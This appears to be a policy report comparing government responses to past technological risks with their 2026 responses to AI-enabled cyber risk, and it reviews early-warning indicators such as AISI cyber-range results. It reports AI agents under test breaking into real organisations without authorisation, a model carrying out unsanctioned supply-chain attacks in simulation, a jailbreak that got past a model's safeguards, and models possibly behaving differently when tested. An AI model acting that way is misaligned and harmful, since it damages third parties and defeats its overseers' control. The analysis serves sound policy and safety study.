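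A real intrusion, code-named Solar Sunrise, hit military networks in early 1998 and strengthened the case for the task force, so the government did not act on the exercise alone. Another serious breach followed in 2008, which William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, described as a wake-up call. The task force's successors became part of US Cyber Command in 2010. The exercise probably brought the first reorganisation forward, but it did not stop intrusions into military networks.

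The government achieved less on civilian networks. Clinton set a five-year goal of protecting the systems essential to the economy and government, and the government set aside more than $500 million for computer security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*. That was about 6% of what the federal government spent on the Y2K date fault. The Pentagon could order changes to its own networks, but private companies own most American power grids and pipelines.

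### Three responses that came after the attack

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It exploited flaws in common software and guessed weak passwords. Because of a design mistake, it infected the same machines repeatedly until they became unusable. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Experts already knew about some of the weaknesses. Morris's father had co-written a paper in 1979 on how easily passwords could be guessed.

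The internet had no one to coordinate a response. Researchers found a fix within a day or so, but many sites had disconnected themselves and couldn't receive it. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University to handle later emergencies and pass on warnings. The center was quick and cheap to set up, and it would have cost no more a year earlier.

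WannaCry is a less excusable case because Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw it exploited. In April, the Shadow Brokers group published an NSA tool that exploited the same flaw. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, used that tool to spread around the world. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst-hit organisations. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, and the health department later estimated the cost at £92 million.

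The National Audit Office investigated that autumn. The department had told trusts in 2014 to move away from old software, and the health service's digital agency had sent alerts about the patch in March and April. The agency had also inspected 88 trusts for cyber security before the attack, and none passed, but it couldn't compel a trust to fix anything. Two reviews had warned the department about the risk by July 2016, and the department published its formal response in July 2017, two months after the attack.

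On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline after criminals infected its business computers with ransomware. They had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company paid $4.4 million, and drivers in several states queued for petrol. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which was responsible for pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines. In 2018 Congress's auditors had found weaknesses in its oversight and reported that its pipeline security branch had only six staff.

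By the end of May, the TSA had ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and name a cybersecurity coordinator. A second order in July required specific protective measures. The TSA could act this quickly because it had held the power to issue such orders since 2001, but for nearly twenty years it had not chosen to use that power on pipelines.

### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

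Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the official COVID-19 inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although many people in 2019 believed it was among the best-prepared countries. The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, dealt with influenza, and ministers virtually abandoned it when they first faced the new virus. Official figures link the virus to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK by June 2023.

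It was sensible to worry about influenza, which had caused four pandemics in the twentieth century and which Hallett still calls the biggest predictable threat from a pathogen. She objects that the focus on influenza excluded everything else, even though there had already been warnings from two coronaviruses. SARS killed 774 people in 2002–03, and MERS spread through South Korean healthcare facilities in 2015. Britain had only a few cases of each.

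One explanation for the failure, given in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), is that planners did not expect people without symptoms to spread the disease. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because Hallett's table of past epidemics lists symptomless infection as widespread in the influenza pandemics too. Her other criticisms seem more important. The strategy gave too little thought to preventing the spread of a disease, and officials had no testing and contact-tracing system that they could expand quickly. Such a system would have been useful against several diseases, including some forms of influenza. Advisers also lacked the freedom to dissent, and ministers did not question them enough.

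### Averted disasters are hard to count

Seven cases can't show how often governments act in time. The figure one would want is

share met in advance = disasters averted ÷ (disasters averted + disasters suffered).

Disasters that happened are easy to find. Most averted ones go unnoticed because successful prevention leaves little evidence that it was needed, which is known as the preparedness paradox. The few that people remember tend to be expensive or disputed. Suppose historians know of ten technological disasters that happened and two others that governments averted. The share averted is then 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If governments also averted another 20 that nobody noticed, the true share is 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%, but the historical record is the same.

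Ignored warnings that came to nothing are also missing. A government that dismissed fifty bad warnings and one good one will be remembered for dismissing the good one, so its officials will look more careless than they were. It is also not always clear which cases to count as averted disasters. The year 2000 fault was one according to the Senate committee, but mostly a false alarm according to Quiggin.

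The best available check is to compare places that faced the same danger but prepared differently, as Quiggin did with Italy. The comparison is imperfect when the less prepared place benefits from repairs made elsewhere. The cases are more useful for learning what helped or hindered particular governments than for estimating how governments behave in general.

### What separated the cases

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why some responses came earlier than others.

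| Case | Fixed date | Convincing demonstration before the harm | Clear owner | Available fix | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 fault | Yes | Small early errors | Yes, each organisation | Yes, but laborious | Before |
| Quantum threat to encryption | No, but officials set targets | Mathematical proof only | For standards, yes | Since 2024 | Before, unfinished |
| Eligible Receiver | No | Yes | Not until 1998 | Partial | After the exercise and a real intrusion |
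| Morris worm | No | No | No | For some flaws | After |
| WannaCry | No | A published attack tool | Divided | Yes | After |
| Colonial Pipeline | No | Earlier attacks on other firms | Yes, but it relied on voluntary rules | Yes | After |
| COVID-19 | No | SARS and MERS | On paper | Partial | Before, for influenza |

The NHS had a fix available for two months before WannaCry, so having a fix was not enough. A demonstration helped the Pentagon but did much less for the civilian infrastructure in the same exercise. The fixed date did the most to prompt action on the year 2000 fault, and no other case had one. Officials can partly make up for the lack of a date by setting a deadline themselves, as they did for encryption, but a deadline that a minister can postpone is weaker than a fixed date.

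Governments mostly acted early on systems they ran themselves, such as tax computers, federal encryption and military networks. They tended to advise and wait when someone else ran the systems. The exception is the Year 2000 computer bug. Private firms paid most of the American bill for fixing it, but they expected to suffer on a known date if they did nothing.

The Firefox flaws and AISI's simulated attacks have already convincingly demonstrated AI-enabled cyber risk, and they are much stronger evidence than the Pentagon had from its advisers in 1996. The risk has no fixed date, and the closest thing to a deadline is the lag before open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which has already shortened. Responsibility for the risk is divided among private developers, several public agencies and the thousands of organisations that run vulnerable systems, much as it was in the NHS.

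Patches exist for some of the flaws, and most of the advice that would have protected Colonial Pipeline still applies. But the risk looks more like WannaCry than the year 2000 problem in two respects. The date fault stayed fixed once a programmer had corrected it, whereas attackers look for another way in, and each new model may find flaws that the last one missed. There is also no patch that reliably keeps an AI agent within its task.

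Britain's experience with influenza suggests that governments can also go wrong by preparing for only one version of a problem. A plan for misuse of AI by criminals, for instance, may not cover AI agents that act without authorisation. Mengesha and colleagues propose working through a wide range of scenarios rather than trying to guess which is most likely. For a scenario in which a model copies itself to rented computers, officials would ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power that agency would need to shut the computers down.

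## What did governments do in 2026, before and after the first serious incidents?

From April to June 2026, governments received warnings about AI-enabled cyber risk, most of them about the capabilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. From July they also had incidents of a new kind to respond to, as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. In the United States, where most of the action took place, the federal government's faster and tougher measures mostly came before these disclosures, contrary to what we would expect if governments acted only after visible harm.

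### Mythos Preview and the June executive order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to a group of technology and security firms, so they could strengthen important systems first. Nolan (2026) reported that the company thought the model might make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, soon confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that major companies with early access also warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure.

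Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model. The White House reportedly also held up Anthropic's plan to offer the model to more firms, partly because officials feared a shortage of computing power. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models, according to California Insider's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*.

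These first steps needed no new powers, but a formal policy took longer. By 21 May the White House had a draft executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Opponents of the draft had spoken to him shortly before, and he told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

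Twelve days later, Trump signed an executive order without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls it nearly identical to a leaked draft. Most of the wording may be the same, but the review period changed in an important way. The signed order allows 30 days, while Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) and CyberScoop had reported up to 90.

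Reports also differ on when the 30 days end. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a review of up to a month before public release. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), places the month before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", who get it ahead of the public. Government testers may therefore have more than a month before the public can use a model. Participation is voluntary, and Trump explicitly ruled out a licensing scheme.

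Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was belatedly rebuilding what it had dismantled in its first year. Trump had indeed repealed many of the previous president's AI rules within hours of returning to office.

Trump signed the order 56 days after Anthropic's announcement and gave agencies up to 60 more days to design the reviews, which makes

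56 + 60 = 116 days,

or just under four months. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months. The reviews would therefore be ready shortly before the earliest date at which anyone might be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview. That margin is narrow, and it assumes that the agencies met their deadline.

Federal networks could get protection sooner because Trump gave CISA only 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. In June, The Record reported faster patching deadlines that fit this instruction, though the order may not have prompted them.

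### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Three days after the release, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter, and the company switched off both models.

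Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, so it was narrower than the worldwide ban on access to Mythos that Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe.

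Lutnick restricted foreign access to the models. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting the models down worldwide. The company's other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview. A government that lacks the power to ban a model outright may still be able to take it off the market by barring a group of users whom the developer can't identify.

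Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and shown how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to it, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the controls kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models. Anthropic ran those tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, so the results deserve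 some caution. But outsiders can easily check the claim, and the government gave no public evidence against it.

Officials had a better argument for acting first and checking afterwards. On 12 June they couldn't know whether there were worse jailbreaks than the one Amazon had found. A short pause while testers looked for others would have been reasonable, though it's harder to see why it lasted 18 days. The pause also harmed security, because organisations lost access to models they were using to find and repair flaws.

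The administration's motives are also open to question. It had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over military use of the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Before the controls, Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute warned that officials could use the new review process against companies they were fighting with. The quarrel probably contributed, but it can't fully explain the controls, since the administration soon asked OpenAI to limit a release as well.

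Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) called the original order the most significant American intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

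By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. These promises may be the most lasting result of the controls, but they are voluntary. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

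Part of the difficulty was the lack of an agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, and an official with such a scale might have asked for a fix instead of a shutdown.

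The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a 2018 export law and on rules meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never used such powers on remote access to an AI model. It had said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

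An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and questions from Congress came within a week in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review.

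Lutnick acted quickly because he could use an existing power, as the Transportation Security Administration did after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but he acted before any known attack with the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his 26 June letter he also kept the right to change the terms "should circumstances change". Other developers now know that he might do the same to them.

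### OpenAI's limited release and the Five Eyes statement

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ready in late June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration barred its public release, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the administration's action as a request. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners and to tell the government who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved the customers one by one.

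No export-control letter to OpenAI has become public, so the restriction is best described as a request that the company accepted. But it wasn't an ordinary request, because Lutnick had shown two weeks earlier what he could do to a developer that displeased him, and OpenAI presented the limited release as the surest way to a wider one. The company also wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, officials lifted this restriction, too, at the end of June.

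On 22 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries published a joint statement. They asked business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, limit who can reach important systems and rehearse their response to a breach. They admitted that none of this advice was new but said AI had made it urgent.

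The statement came 76 days after the Mythos announcement and was not binding, but it may have helped security managers who needed their board's approval for a larger budget. The agencies also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, while the American government was preventing foreigners from using two of the most capable models for that work. Axios reported that removing the models had already hurt the cyber capabilities of allied countries. The Commerce Department and the two American agencies that signed the statement probably had not coordinated their plans.

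### The incidents, and when they really began

The first of the summer's incidents became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the agents had gained access to the production database, which holds the data a live service runs on. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in an August 2026 investigation that about 700 agents had taken part.

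On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. ITPro later counted four versions of Claude involved in such breaches. AISI also reported that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people. In Australia, the Medicare healthcare breach led Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to warn that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

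Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations dated back to April. At least one real break-in had therefore probably happened before Trump signed the June order, so officials who thought they were acting in advance were already late. Anthropic may not have known about the break-in at the time either.

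The officials still deserve credit for acting on a warning, and they could respond only to what they knew. They knew that attackers could use AI agents, because Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. But nobody had yet disclosed a case in which an agent broke into an organisation without an attacker directing it, and the measures officials chose would have done little to prevent one. Most of the June order is about strengthening the government's own systems, and its voluntary reviews cover models that a developer is about to share with other organisations. The export controls kept foreigners from accessing a finished product. Neither the reviews nor the controls cover an agent that leaves its test environment inside an American laboratory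 while American staff are watching.

Trump's order also didn't require developers to report incidents. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry about "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever they happen to hear about and miss whatever developers conceal. The June controls may have made this worse, because a company that had just seen Anthropic lose its best product after someone reported a problem would have less reason to report its own. Requiring companies to report incidents could help, especially if those that reported promptly received more lenient treatment.

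### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The main federal response to the summer's incidents was a single page. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists what the companies promised:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise gaining access to systems they shouldn't;
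- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The promise to monitor models during training addresses the summer's incidents more directly than anything in the June order. The weakness is enforcement. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", and the signatories say only that it might make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law. President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, and three years later, after several break-ins, the federal government was still relying on voluntary promises.

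Trump also ordered agencies on the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which presumably explains CAISI's new name. On 4 October, after meeting the companies' leaders, he announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It is to coordinate federal policy, consult companies and the public, and write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, about 200 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

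The director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office lead the task force. Its leaders do not include the heads of CISA, the NSA and CAISI, who know most about cyber threats and model testing, though the director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. The Pentagon found after its 1997 exercise that a coordinating body can help when responsibility is scattered, but it gave its task force operational work, while this one's first task is to write a report.

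### Britain's October package

On 12 October Narayan announced a set of British measures. The most concrete would extend two pilot schemes that use frontier models to look for weaknesses in government systems. According to WAM (2026), the pilots had already helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. AISI was also testing the latest models, after work with developers and the American government. The rest of the package was about possible law. Ministers would look at stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, and at ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

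Narayan promised to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that even incident reporting, the most modest idea, was only under consideration. A reporting requirement might also apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to the companies whose models caused the incident.

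Her criticism of the legal proposals seems right. A hospital may not know that an AI agent broke into its systems, or whose agent it was, so a rule that covers only victims would leave officials without much of the information they need. Her criticism is less fair to the pilots, which had already repaired real systems without any new law. The thousand fixes are hard to assess without knowing how serious the flaws were, but they are another example of governments' tendency to act earliest on systems they run themselves.

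The package was also partly early action for Britain, because Narayan was responding to break-ins at foreign companies and an attack in Australia. He argued that Britain should prepare before it suffered something similar, much as California had done after Hurricane Katrina.

### Laws and bills

American states did more than the federal government to create binding rules. Crowell & Moring write that the breaches helped prompt a wave of state laws that require companies to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and, in Illinois, undergo safety audits. California passed laws in the autumn that create a process for validating AI auditors. The incidents don't fully explain these laws, because state legislatures usually work on bills for months, and some of these were probably under way before July.

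The main bill in Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which would turn several of the Accord's promises into law, including risk management inside companies and outside evaluation. It had not passed by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill to expand safety incident reporting and to override only weaker state laws. The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

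In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they plan to find out what happened and advise Congress. The caucus can't issue orders, but it may help Congress understand an incident sooner. After winning both chambers in the midterm elections, Democrats promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

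### Warnings against incidents

The table lists the main national and international measures. For measures that followed warnings, the day count starts at the Mythos announcement on 7 April, except for the export controls, where it starts at the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. For measures that followed incidents, it starts at Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. The last column is the least certain because governments and companies seldom announce that they have stopped taking a voluntary scheme seriously.

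| Date | Action | What prompted it | Days elapsed | Binding or voluntary | Still in force in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Meeting with bank chiefs | Mythos Preview | Exact date unclear | Advice | One-off |
| May | CAISI agreements with three developers | Concern about frontier models | 24–44 | Voluntary | Probably |
| 2 June | Executive order | Mythos Preview | 56 | Voluntary for developers, binding on agencies | Probably |
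| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jailbreak found by Amazon | 3 | Binding | No, withdrawn on 30 June |
| 22 June | Five Eyes statement | Advances in frontier AI | 76 | Advice | Yes, as advice |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Government request over cyber risk | 80 | Voluntary, under pressure | No |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Incidents and calls for regulation | 75 | Voluntary | Probably |
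| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | The same | 80 | Binds no company | Yes, with its report due in February |
| 12 October | UK package | Incidents, including the one in Australia | 88 | No new duty on developers | Pilots probably, legal changes undecided |

The warnings produced faster federal action than the incidents did. Trump signed an executive order within eight weeks of the Mythos announcement, and Lutnick restricted two models three days after their release. The Accord came almost eleven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. These intervals depend on the starting dates chosen, since the administration may have known about Mythos before 7 April. But Lutnick's restrictions came so quickly that the federal response to the incidents was slower by any reasonable choice of dates.

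The warnings also led to the strongest measure, Lutnick's export controls, which were the only national action in the table that legally restricted a developer. He imposed them before any developer had disclosed that its agents had broken into a real organisation without an attacker directing them. But the controls lasted less than three weeks and addressed a jailbreak that may have given attackers nothing new. The incidents led to promises that fit the danger better, and they helped bring about state laws that will probably outlast all the other measures.

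This is evidence against the theory that governments need a focusing event, though it doesn't refute it. The summer's break-ins alarmed specialists, but they didn't visibly disrupt daily life, and their best-known victim was a technology company that few voters had heard of. The break-ins may have been too mild to show what a government would do after a serious AI-enabled attack on, say, a power grid. Washington also had less left to do in the autumn because it had already set up a process for reviewing models in June.

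Experience of past attacks, as well as warnings, may have prompted governments to act in the spring. The bankers Bessent and Powell called in had spent years defending against ordinary hackers, and officials remembered WannaCry, Colonial Pipeline and the recent espionage campaign that used Claude Code. They could easily imagine what an attacker would do with a model like Mythos. Bussell's work on natural disasters suggests that such memories give leaders a stronger reason to prepare. If so, governments may find it easier to act early on AI-enabled cyber risk than on dangers nobody has yet experienced, and the spring of 2026 is a poor guide to how they would treat those dangers.

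## Which signals can warn a government early enough?

The warnings that prompted governments to act in the spring of 2026 came mostly from tests of a single model. Officials who want earlier or more reliable notice can track early-warning indicators, which are quantities whose changes should precede harm. The four main kinds for AI-enabled cyber risk are capability test results, signs of misuse, measures of how exposed the likely targets are, and reports of incidents and near misses.

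### How long a task can a model complete?

AISI maintains a set of self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

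In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering.

The revision matters a great deal for slow measures such as laws. If capability grows at a steady rate,

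growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time).

Suppose a law takes 18 months to draft, pass and bring into force. Under the November estimate, a doubling time of 8 months, the horizon would grow about 5-fold (2^(18 ÷ 8)) over that period, from 16 minutes to about an hour and a quarter. Under the February estimate, 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold (2^(18 ÷ 4.7)), to nearly four hours. A legislator who relied on the November estimate would have planned for a third of the growth that the February estimate implied. Tasks that are 14 times as long don't mean 14 times as much harm, but a law written for what models can do today could be badly out of date when it takes effect.

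Progress outpaced even the faster estimate. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours, a 30-fold increase or 4.9 doublings, should take about 23 months. But by May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. This comparison somewhat overstates how far progress outpaced the estimate, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time and there were only six tasks. AISI says it can't yet tell whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

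The indicator also stops working once models become good enough. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the set can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed too often. Attackers have no such limit, so the published figures understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

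A trend of this kind suits decisions with long lead times, such as budgets and legislation. It gives months or years of notice that something is coming, but little indication of exactly when.

### A 32-step attack and a harder one

AISI also tests models on its simulated networks, or cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The table shows how far models got in 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

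| Model | Weights | Results published | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April–May | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | May | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July | None | 11 |
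| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading American models | Closed | July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported two successes for GPT-5.5 and AISI later reported three, an almost meaningless difference. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed runs. Before any model had finished the attack, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so officials following that figure could have anticipated a complete attack.

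They had no such notice on a harder range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a hardened network with no intentional route through it, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. The newer model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168.

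GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that it outperformed every other model on The Last Ones. Success on Zero Energy therefore went from no attempts to all of them within one generation of models. A test that every model fails gives no warning before one passes, so governments need tests of intermediate difficulty as well as the hardest one.

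Most of these tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack, so they provide little evidence about agents that act without authorisation. In a simulation that did test for this, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. A laboratory that sees a rise like this can strengthen its controls before it gives the next model internet access.

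How much notice a test gives also depends on when laws and agreements let testers access the model. A test before release might give a government a few weeks, enough time to brief banks or delay a product but not to replace a hospital's computers.

### Simulated networks and defended ones

A model that gets through a cyber range might still fail against a real organisation. The Last Ones has a route deliberately built in for the attacker, nobody defending the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is more realistic, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways it was easier than it should have been. No security team was watching. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems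 without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking.

Other differences make the test too hard. Real networks have careless users and forgotten old machines, and Zero Energy had neither. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)), since a larger budget or a human expert's help could improve them. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

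Haigh urged organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, though he said the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it can evade a capable security team.

A commercial evaluation suggests that a model's ability to evade detection is worth tracking separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's average score on finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. The model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular sells such evaluations, but it has no obvious reason to invent a difference between the two scores. A similarly fast rise in the evasion score would give organisations that rely on spotting intruders more reason to worry than a model solving another cyber range.

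### The window before anyone can download it

A capability test can give governments a rough deadline, because open-weight models take time to catch up with the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this lag a "preparation time". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, on 7 April. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched it between 7 August and 7 November.

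The first success by an open-weight model came earlier. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) published a joint test with AISI in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack once in ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later published them. If Moonshot kept to its plan, the interval was 111 days, and the model was available a few days before the 1 August deadline for the American reviews that Trump ordered in June.

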